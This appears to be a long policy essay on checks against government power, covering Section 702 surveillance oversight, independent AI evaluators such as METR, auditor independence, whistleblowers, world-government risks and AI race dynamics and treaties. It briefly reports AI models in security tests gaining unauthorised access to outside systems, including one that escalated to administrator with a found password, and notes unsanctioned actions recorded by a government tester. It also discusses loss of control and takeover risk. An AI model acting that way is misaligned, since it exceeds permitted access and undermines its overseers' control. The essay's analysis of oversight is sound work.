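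The two sides describe the filters very differently. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* treats them as a way to avoid audits, and contrasts them with FBI director Kash Patel's claim that searches were more than 99% compliant. The Volokh Conspiracy describes the filters as a drop-down menu that nobody originally considered a search. It says the Justice Department now treats each use as a separate search, with records and restrictions.

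Even if the mistake was innocent, a compliance rate covers only the searches in the log. About 7,302 of the 7,413 logged searches, or 98.5%, followed the rules. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts had also made 2,000 unlogged searches with the filters. The true compliance rate would have been 7,302 out of 9,413, or 78%, but an auditor who checked every log entry would still have reported 98.5%.

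AI could make this gap much larger. If a model read the whole database and wrote a summary for an analyst, the summary could reveal an American's messages even though nobody had typed that person's name. A law that requires approval for each "search" might not apply. The law would have to cover what analysts see as well as what they ask for.

### An expired law that kept working

When Section 702 came up for renewal in April 2026, lawmakers from both parties wanted agencies to get a court's approval before searching the collected data for an American's communications. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports that Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Congress that requiring a separate warrant for information the government had already collected lawfully would be a mistake. According to Locke Step, a federal judge in Brooklyn had already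 held that the FBI violated the Fourth Amendment by searching for one US resident's messages without a warrant, although she let prosecutors keep the evidence.

Congress passed two short extensions in April while it debated. The House also passed a three-year renewal, by 235 votes to 191. The bill required FBI lawyers to approve searches and allowed up to five years in prison for deliberate misuse, but it did not require a warrant. House leaders had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency to win over some Republicans, and on 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the bill. The House then rejected a three-week extension, and the law lapsed on 12 June.

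Concern about abuse only partly explains the opposition to the last extension. According to Locke Step, nineteen Republicans voted against it because it had no warrant rule, while Democrats had refused to support any extension unless the president withdrew his acting Director of National Intelligence.

Surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed because the law lets the court's yearly approvals run their full term. The court had renewed them in March, so agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. The new Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not caused a substantial decline in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wants a renewal soon, so that companies don't start refusing to cooperate.

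The administration wants Congress to act before the year ends. More than two dozen civil liberties groups oppose putting a renewal in the annual defence bill, because lawmakers could not then vote separately on a warrant rule. They argue in a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* that cheap AI analysis makes reform more urgent. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include a renewal, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Representative Jim Himes, who will probably chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, has warned Republicans that the next Congress will pass a "very different" law.

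Expiry dates are still useful. The 2024 reforms were part of a renewal bill, and the government would have had little reason to accept them if the power had been permanent. But the lapse shows that a power can remain in use for nine months after the statute authorizing it expires. If Congress gives an AI regulator a power that expires after three years, it should also specify whether orders already in force expire with it.

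### What has happened to the watchers

In January 2025 President Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That left one member, too few for the board to act formally. Two of the removed members sued, and a district judge ruled for them in May 2025, but the government appealed.

A lawyer for the privacy board's Democratic members told the D.C. Circuit on 17 November 2026 that Congress had meant to make the board independent when it moved it out of the Executive Office of the President and deleted a clause saying that members served at the president's pleasure (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The statute doesn't expressly protect members from dismissal, and after *Slaughter* a court might not honour that protection even if it did. But the board only reads classified files and advises the president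 and Congress, and it can't give orders to anyone. If even its members have no protection, an independent federal office that tests AI models and publishes the results will be hard to create.

The board's staff have continued to publish, including the April report on Section 702. They wrote it after the president had removed the members most likely to disagree, and while he was asking Congress to renew the programme. Sceptics therefore have less reason to rely on it, although the removals don't show that it is wrong.

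In January 2025, the president also dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Defense Department, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September that he had broken the law. She did not reinstate those who had sued, because he could give the notice and dismiss them again. The notice requirement did not delay these dismissals, and even when a president follows it, it delays a dismissal by a month at most.

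An inspector general can find errors that a court misses. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general identified seventeen significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. Surveillance court judges had approved every application. Locke Step argues that investigators could count the errors only because FBI agents had sworn to written applications, which a database search does not require. The paper is replying to some people who take the errors as proof that warrants are worthless.

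No existing body fully meets the four conditions.

| Body | Information | Authority | Motive | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance court | Mostly what the government reports | Can refuse, limit or end surveillance | Professional duty, but often no opposing lawyer | Strong, because judges have life tenure |
| Intelligence committees | Classified briefings, sometimes incomplete | Strong for a majority, weak for one member | Depends heavily on party | The president can't dismiss members, but party leaders can influence them |
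| Oversight board | Classified files | Can only advise and publish | Privacy is its main job | Weak since 2025, with a court case pending |
| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records | Can recommend changes and refer crimes to prosecutors | Their job is to find misconduct | Weak, because the president can dismiss them |
| Ordinary courts | Very little before a leak or a prosecution | Can declare a programme illegal | Strong for the people who sue | Strong, because judges have life tenure |

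The courts have the most independence and authority but depend on others for facts. The board and the inspectors general can find facts but can't stop anything, and the president has shown that he can remove them. The system works best when those who find the facts can share them with those who have the authority to act, but secrecy often prevents this.

The surveillance court benefits from hearing an opposing lawyer. It can now appoint outside experts, and according to the Volokh Conspiracy, one of them warned it that vetting travellers could expose Americans' identities. The court's rules now limit what the NSA may pass on. The court also does more than rubber-stamp requests. In February 2025 it refused a proposed surveillance programme aimed at drug trafficking, then approved it in April after the agencies had tightened their rules on Americans' information.

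### Did oversight fail, or was it slow?

Critics say these institutions failed until somebody leaked. That is accurate for the abuses of the Church Committee era and the telephone records. Defenders say the system eventually corrected itself, and they can point to the end of bulk collection and the 94% fall in FBI searches since 2022.

Each side is mostly describing a different kind of abuse. Overseers inside the system found the NSA's improper list, the FBI's 278,000 searches, the errors about Page and the unlogged filters. In all four cases, officials had broken a rule that their overseers already accepted. The telephone records programme was different because government lawyers and judges had approved it in secret. The insiders checked whether the NSA followed the programme's rules, but they were much worse at asking whether the programme was legal. It took a leak before opposing lawyers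 could challenge its legality in open court.

The record can't show what share of abuses overseers catch, because it leaves out abuses that nobody found. It also leaves out abuses that officials never attempted because they expected an audit.

The record shows that correction can be slow. The surveillance court criticised the FBI's improper searches in October 2018, but Congress did not tighten the law until April 2024. The court renewed the programme every year in between. A developer that produced a new generation of models every 120 days would produce about sixteen generations in that time.

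An AI law could avoid secret legal interpretations more easily than the other problems in this record. In 2024 Congress gave the government 180 days to review the surveillance court's important rulings for release. The deadline for the March ruling on filters passed on 13 September 2026 with the ruling still secret, and Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff of California could only write a letter asking why. Congress could instead make such rulings public automatically at the deadline, with only the secret details removed, unless the government persuaded a judge to allow more time.

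## Auditors, evaluators and companies as checks

Brivael Le Pogam complained that Amodei's November plan aligns AI systems but not the officials who could shut them down. He calls the essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. According to Freedom Bunker, he also expects companies with large legal teams to write the rules and shut everyone else out.

Other lawyers and commentators had raised similar doubts that autumn. Byrne (2026), in *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, saw no evidence that total state control was the right response to the danger, and said one could just as easily argue for making Anthropic publish its models' weights. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, found it dangerously unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

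Le Pogam overstates his case a little, because the plan does include a defined administrative process and some private testing. But the government would license the private testers. If it could also withdraw the licences freely, an evaluator that embarrassed the agency would risk its business.

Outside evaluators could still help to control officials, because they can use the same measurements to show that a company was careless or that an order was dishonest. If an evaluator has already published results for a blocked model and its rivals, a judge or a senator can compare them without relying on the agency's figures. The evaluator needs access to the models, freedom to publish, and an income that neither the company nor the Secretary can cut off, but it doesn't need the power to overrule the Secretary.

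### Who chooses and who pays

Credit-rating agencies are the standard warning against letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that wanted to sell mortgage bonds paid an agency such as Moody's to rate them, and could go to a competitor if it expected a better rating there. According to the official inquiry, Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Some of those downgrades would have happened even without this conflict of interest, because honest analysts also failed to foresee the collapse in house prices.

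An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives cleaner evidence. Industrial plants there hired and paid their own pollution auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants. The regulator assigned auditors to those plants at random, a central fund paid the auditors, and other inspectors repeated some measurements. Under the old arrangement, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%, and the plants then polluted less.

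The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. It is also easier to remeasure a chimney's smoke than to resolve an inconclusive AI safety test. Even so, the result is a good reason not to let developers choose their own auditors.

Letting companies choose their auditors can weaken oversight even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of five evaluators has a 20% chance of mistakenly clearing a dangerous model. If the law assigns one at random, the chance of a false clearance is 20%. If the company can hire all five and publish only the report it likes best, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, assuming their mistakes are independent. A law could prevent this by making companies disclose every evaluator they hire.

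SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers gain a defence against some lawsuits. This would give companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, another California bill introduced that year, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, and that the public be able to report auditors' misconduct to it.

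In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes requiring each frontier developer to engage at least one qualified evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and make sure they had money and access. The proposal appears to let developers choose their own evaluators, which is the part of the old Gujarat audit system that most needed changing.

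Paying evaluators from taxes would remove their financial dependence on developers, but it can also subsidise the industry. The big Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection in 1906 because it helped them sell to Europe, and they persuaded Congress to keep funding it from the Treasury, according to *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* in Malone News, a polemical newsletter that regards the inspection law as regulatory capture. Charging developers a compulsory fee, paid into a fund they don't control, would avoid both the dependence and the subsidy.

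### Bank examiners

Amodei models embedded evaluators on bank supervision. Teams of government examiners monitor the largest American banks year-round. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, or withhold its records from them.

But access does little good if nobody acts on what the examiners find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them. Depositors could not react to the warnings because they were confidential.

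Pressure on an examiner can also come from the examiner's own employer. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, who had been examining Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over the finding, and a court threw out her lawsuit.

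Bank supervisors keep their findings secret partly because a bad report could start a run on a bank. AI companies face no exact equivalent. Thieves could use a published security flaw, but an evaluator can usually report that a flaw exists without explaining how to exploit it. AI evaluators could therefore publish much more than bank supervisors do.

### METR's place inside Anthropic

Anthropic began its own version in October 2026. It gave six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees may publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic may remove only limited material, such as customer data, legally privileged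 information and some details of how its models are built.

METR accepts no pay for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* discloses that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them.

| Examiner | Who chooses | Who pays | What the public learns | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-rating agency | The company selling the bonds | The same company | The rating | The company, by hiring a competitor |
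| Bank examiners | The government | Mostly the banks, through compulsory fees | Very little | The government |
| Gujarat auditors after the reform | The regulator, at random | A central fund | Little, because reports go to the regulator | The regulator |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR's donors | METR's findings, with some redactions | Either side |

The arrangement's main weakness is that Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and can also ask it to leave. Anthropic would be most tempted to do so just before a damaging report. A statute could give evaluators a fixed term and let a company remove them early only if it proves misconduct to a judge.

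Embedding evaluators also creates a security risk, because a team that works inside several rival companies would hold secrets worth billions. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### The November assessment

On 5 November METR published a separate investigation into how much AI was already speeding up AI research. It had begun this work before the embedded arrangement. Between 12 August and 29 October its staff studied Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed the company's researchers.

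METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of test scores, the speed-up is 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the speed-up.

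METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but considers that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those guesses as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up one researcher doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

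The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that this had happened and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop the acceleration. METR found none that would stop it in the next 12 months, but its understanding of them changed several times during the investigation. Forecasts depend on this finding more than any other, and readers can't check the analysis behind it.

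Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would have been "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, but only the second concerns safety, and an outsider can't tell which one explains a particular deletion. Redactions were a much smaller problem in METR's spring study of four companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it notes, no company removed anything important to the report's conclusions. A second evaluator could read the full November evidence and say publicly whether it agreed, without revealing what was redacted.

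Even with the redactions, METR told the public things that Anthropic had not. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said the public version of the risk report understated how much progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

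Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

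METR's central estimate, a doubling, is exactly at that threshold, and its range runs from 1.3 to 3. If AI causes 80% of a doubling, AI alone raises the pace from 1 to 1.8, so whether the threshold is met also depends on whether the other 20% counts. An outside evaluator should settle such doubts, because Anthropic has an incentive to settle them in its own favour.

### Are the evaluators too close to the companies?

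Some conservative critics doubt that METR would seriously challenge Anthropic. Townhall's *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI* (2026), which draws on a New York Post report, lists several connections between the two, and the main ones are real. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and separated from it in 2023. Paul Christiano, who founded the centre, had worked with Amodei at OpenAI. He was an early trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, until he took a government job in 2024.

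Townhall also alleges that METR's leaders have professional or family ties to Christiano. It further alleges that donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, have invested in Anthropic and supported METR's "broader orbit", a phrase too vague to show who funded METR itself. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. It denies that it has a conflict of interest.

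Hot Air claims that Anthropic, its investors and people around them directly control the institutions that would do the auditing, and that nobody else has the expertise. It gives no good evidence of control, and the second claim is wrong because Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the same models. Freedom Bunker reports that in late July the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

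METR's publications are also evidence that Anthropic does not control it. In May, METR (2026) said that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. The November reviews were also awkward for Anthropic.

Harsh findings don't fully prove independence, though. Amodei wants a law to slow recursive self-improvement, and a report that AI is speeding up research helps him argue for it. The report also appeared two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to investors, who may have liked the news of faster progress. The more serious worry is that people with the same training and beliefs will overlook or exaggerate the same dangers without anyone telling them to. If so, the solution is to add evaluators with different donors and views rather than exclude METR, one of the few outside groups that have done this work.

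### Employees, reporters and prospectuses

Evaluators mostly see what a company shows them, and employees may know what it has left out. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but its main protection covers only those whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who came across a falsified test would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking, though many dangerous things an AI company could do are legal.

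Companies have also used money to keep people quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after reporters exposed it.

Some employees now speak openly about the risks of AI. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of public posts, in which he estimated a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within the decade. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, supported the warning and kept his job.

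Such warnings get attention, but a regulator can't do much with one person's probability estimate. An employee can help more by telling an evaluator which logs to read. The evaluator can then confirm or dismiss the suspicion, and the employee doesn't have to smuggle documents out. A law could protect these conversations even when the employee turns out to be wrong, as long as the concern was honest.

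Companies also can't easily mislead investors, because securities law penalises false statements to them. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials and changed system settings. About a month before Amodei's essay, the prospectus also revealed the delay in training the next model. It described the delay as protection against theft of the model's weights, whereas Amodei presented it as part of slowing down, and readers could compare the two accounts. A privately held company doesn't have to publish a prospectus, so an incident reporting law would have to require such disclosures.

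### Companies that refuse

Companies can also check a government by declining to work for it, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Patel praises the refusal because it helps to establish that democratic governments don't do such things. He also thinks AI suppliers' bargaining power will grow, because once AI is part of everything a technology company makes, the company may give up a small defence contract to keep its AI supplier.

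But Patel doubts that refusals can stop a determined government, because it can go to another supplier. Suppose that each company able to do a job would refuse an abusive request 80% of the time. The government would fail 80% of the time if only one company could do the job, but only 21% of the time (0.8⁷) if seven could, because all seven would have to refuse. If an open-weight model could do the job, the government would never fail, because the developer can't refuse anyone who has downloaded the model.

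A government can put pressure on three companies more easily than on thirty, so having few suppliers doesn't solve the problem. If Patel's forecast for open models is right, a refusal by every leading company would delay mass surveillance by only about a year. That year could still matter if it included an election or gave Congress time to pass a law.

Competition among AI companies protects users better than it restrains governments. Patel likes Amodei's suggestion that companies should write different rules for their models' conduct and let users choose among them. If an official persuaded one company to make its model defend the president's tariffs, users could notice and switch to another company's model. This protection disappears if one agency can pressure every company at once, which is a reason to bar a licensing agency from considering a model's political opinions.

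Open models give citizens more durable access to AI because nobody can withdraw a model from people who already have a copy. Anthropic, by contrast, could withdraw two of its models from everyone in June. A reporter can also run an open model on her own computer without revealing her questions to a company or the state. Criminals and the police get the same benefit. Patel thinks AI increases whatever power people already have, and governments start with a monopoly on legal force. A citizens' group could use a model to find corrupt contracts among thousands of public records, but it would still need a prosecutor and a court to act on them.

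### Who elected the companies?

Nobody voted for Amodei or Altman, so it may seem undemocratic for them to frustrate an elected government. In their 2023 essay *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that private companies should not control the technology alone. They propose that the government develop its own models, with public input and political oversight. People could then compare companies' models with the government's. But the public developer would also supply officials with AI and take their orders, so it would need its own protection from them.

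A check on government doesn't always need a democratic mandate. Newspapers and defence lawyers restrain governments every day without one. A company that declines a government contract doesn't command anyone, and elected leaders can still hire a competitor. Refusal is a weak check because suppliers are easy to replace, but it is acceptable in a democracy for the same reason. If one company pulled so far ahead that no other could do the work, its refusal would become a veto over public policy, and the case for putting that decision under elected control would be much stronger.

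## International control and the risk of a global authority

If the United States slows its own AI companies, Chinese developers can carry on with the work, much as a competitor can take a contract that one company refuses. Many people who want a slowdown therefore conclude that it has to be international. The employees' letter of July asked for an international effort. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety, but he would keep the export controls on chips and says authoritarian states must not build AI first.

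An international rule needs an enforcer, and it is less clear who would check that enforcer than who would check a national regulator. A president who misuses an AI law faces judges, state governments, the next election and foreign rivals. A world authority strong enough to stop any country from training a model might face no rival government. Its opponents would have no country beyond its reach to move to, and a court that ruled against it would have to rely on that same authority to carry out the ruling.

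### A world that may need policing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for taking such an authority seriously in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

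His main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but physicists learned this only by investigating. Bostrom's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If technology keeps developing, people may at some point gain the ability to devastate civilisation. He sets the bar at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.
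2. States cannot reliably stop small groups from secretly doing things that almost everyone condemns.
3. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
4. Many people and states act out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
5. Under these conditions, such a technology would make devastation extremely likely.
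6. Nobody can realistically halt all invention or change everyone's motives, so a general remedy has to change the second and third conditions.

To change the second condition, states would need what Bostrom calls preventive policing. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss at least eight. Bostrom therefore imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI software analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

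Policing citizens does little good if the danger comes from governments, for instance because the country that strikes first would win a war. To address that danger, Bostrom turns to a global institution that could compel every state. The same institution could also force a state to monitor its citizens if it refused because its constitution protects their privacy. He adds that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, one dominant superpower could fill this role.

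Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He says he has left out almost all the arguments against surveillance and global governance, and he does not say whether they would be desirable overall. He warns that if a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". His argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns.

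That last limit is hard to enforce. Bostrom points out that a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning, so states would have to build the surveillance system in advance and perhaps leave it mostly unused. He concedes that this would make oppression more likely. The promise to use the system only in an emergency would exist only on paper, because the same body would be the only one able to break it or enforce it.

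The argument for watching everyone doesn't yet apply to AI. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, so an authority could inspect data centres instead of monitoring individuals. The freedom tags would become relevant if a small group could cause a catastrophe with a model that ran on ordinary computers, which a sufficiently dangerous open-weight model could make possible. Someone who fears universal surveillance may therefore have a reason to support early limits on training.

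### A government without rivals

In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) treats world government as a catastrophic risk in its own right.

In a 2005 Econlib post, Caplan argued that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders hands power to successors who still believe in it. As long as freer countries exist, the regime must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders learn may destroy their faith in the regime. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had travelled in Western Europe and Canada before he led the Soviet Union, is an example. A single world government would have no rival to keep up with, and its future leaders would have no freer country to compare it with.

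In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He admitted that this involved guesswork, and warned that people who turn to world government to prevent global catastrophes could easily be preparing the way for something worse. The law professor Ilya Somin adds, in the Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government*, that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet" by moving abroad.

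Caplan's evidence is a handful of regimes, and not all of them fit his argument. North Korea has passed power down through three generations of one family while sharing a border with a rich democracy. Outside pressure evidently doesn't always end a tyranny, but tyrannies may still last longer without it. AI could also weaken that pressure, because a ruler who relied on machines that obeyed him would need fewer believers to succeed him.

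The disagreement between Bostrom's argument and Caplan's is largely about probabilities. Suppose a world authority would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 2%, and a permanent tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe. The authority would then be worth having only if its chance of becoming a permanent tyranny were below about 8%. Nobody can estimate any of these numbers well. An authority that can only count chips would be much less likely to become a tyranny than one with an army, so whether an authority is worth having depends heavily on its design.

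Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded Palantir, gives Caplan's fear a religious form. In lectures in 2025 he interpreted the Antichrist as a possible "one-world state" and named Bostrom among its "legionnaires", according to The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror*. He thinks such a government could seize power by promising to protect people from AI or global warming. This adds no evidence to Caplan's case, but it offers a plausible reason people might accept such a government, since frightened people accept powers they would otherwise reject. Thiel also calls America the natural candidate both to hold back the Antichrist and to become it, because a power strong enough to resist a world state could turn into one.

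Thiel makes a different argument about China. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV called for more international regulation of AI. Walters (2026), in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*, reports Thiel's reply that the pope might influence some Americans but hardly anyone in China, and so would slow only one side. A treaty that bound China would answer this objection to a unilateral slowdown, but it might increase Thiel's fear of a world state.

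### What the winner of a race would win

Some people would avoid both a treaty and a world government by having the United States build superintelligence first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this plan defeats itself. They borrow two assumptions from its supporters without defending them. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. On those assumptions, they say, a state has to get past three dangers to win:

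- War: if superintelligence could cancel China's nuclear deterrent, Beijing would have reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. It might instead steal the model's weights and keep up. Better security would make theft harder, but it would also make an attack more tempting.
- Loss of control: nobody could stop a system that can defeat armies if it turned on its makers. Its advantage would be decisive only if its abilities grew too fast for rivals to catch up, which would also leave little time to develop controls.
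- Concentrated power: a system that can overpower foreign armies can overpower domestic opponents too.

If a state had a 70% chance of getting past each of the three dangers (an illustrative figure), its chance of getting past all three would be only 34%.

The danger of concentrated power matters most for Madison's question. Supporters of a race often say democracies must win to protect liberty and the separation of powers. Katzke and Futerman reply that a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment would control the winning system, and would have the same advantage over Congress and the courts as over China. Constitutional checks would then depend on that group's goodwill. A race makes this worse because the project would have to move quickly and in secret, leaving legislators little chance to shape it. A government could try to divide control among several bodies, but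 it would have to design that division in a hurry.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let q be the chance that the rival is holding back. Holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so a state should hold back if q is more than 1/9, or about 11%. With these payoffs, even poor inspections would give a state enough confidence in its rival to hold back.

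The result depends heavily on the numbers, as changing one at a time shows.

| Change to the example | A state should hold back if the chance that its rival is doing so exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Mutual restraint is worth 3 instead of 10 | 50% |
| Being left behind is worth −50 instead of 0 | 86% |
| Winning alone is worth 12 instead of 2 | No chance is high enough |

The third row is a problem for Katzke and Futerman, because they assume that states count being at a rival's mercy among the worst outcomes. If they are right, a treaty needs good inspections. Supporters of the race would choose the last row, which turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

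In another of the paper's examples, Washington believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, but that there is a 20% chance China will build it if Washington holds back. If Washington considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead, but it would stop if inspections convinced it that the chance of a Chinese project was only 5%.

### States that inspect each other

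A treaty under which states inspect each other is a compromise between an AI race and a world government. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check the declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. The agency treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so inspectors know roughly how small a loss they need to be able to detect.

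The record of nuclear inspection is mixed. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency found discrepancies in North Korea's declaration in 1992, but it could only report them. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. An AI agreement would have to cover the United States and China fully, but the nuclear treaty recognises both as nuclear powers, so they choose which of their civilian nuclear sites to open to inspectors.

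Treaties between rivals are a closer precedent. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors beside a plant in Utah. Both teams could check what left the gates but couldn't tour the plants. Since 1991, Brazilian and Argentine inspectors have checked the nuclear sites in each other's countries.

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. On the earlier assumptions about chip speed, 16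 of these chips would take about five years to reach the 10^24 limit.

The longer a secret project takes, the more likely it is to be discovered. If inspectors and spies together had a 20% chance of discovering a project each month, they would catch a year-long project 93% of the time but one lasting two months only 36% of the time.

| What inspectors would check | What they would learn | What could stay secret |
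|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and sales | How many chips exist and who has them | Chip designs |
| Data centres | How many chips are there and how much power they use | Customers' names and data |
| Large training runs | How much computation a run used | Model weights, code and training data |
| Research | Whether anyone is working on banned methods | Very little |

Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that they endanger a country's security. Counting chips meets both requirements fairly well. But the draft also bans some research, because better methods could produce a dangerous model with less computation. Verifying that ban means watching scientists, which is the closest the draft comes to the surveillance Bostrom describes.

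Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI, partly because such a project would need the largest data centres. That looks doubtful in 2026, because the companies closest to superintelligence sell their frontier models to the public and use the same chips for research and for serving customers. The draft limits all large training runs, so inspectors would not have to tell the two apart. But its limit is about a thousandth of the computation that today's frontier models reportedly use, so it would also stop ordinary commercial progress.

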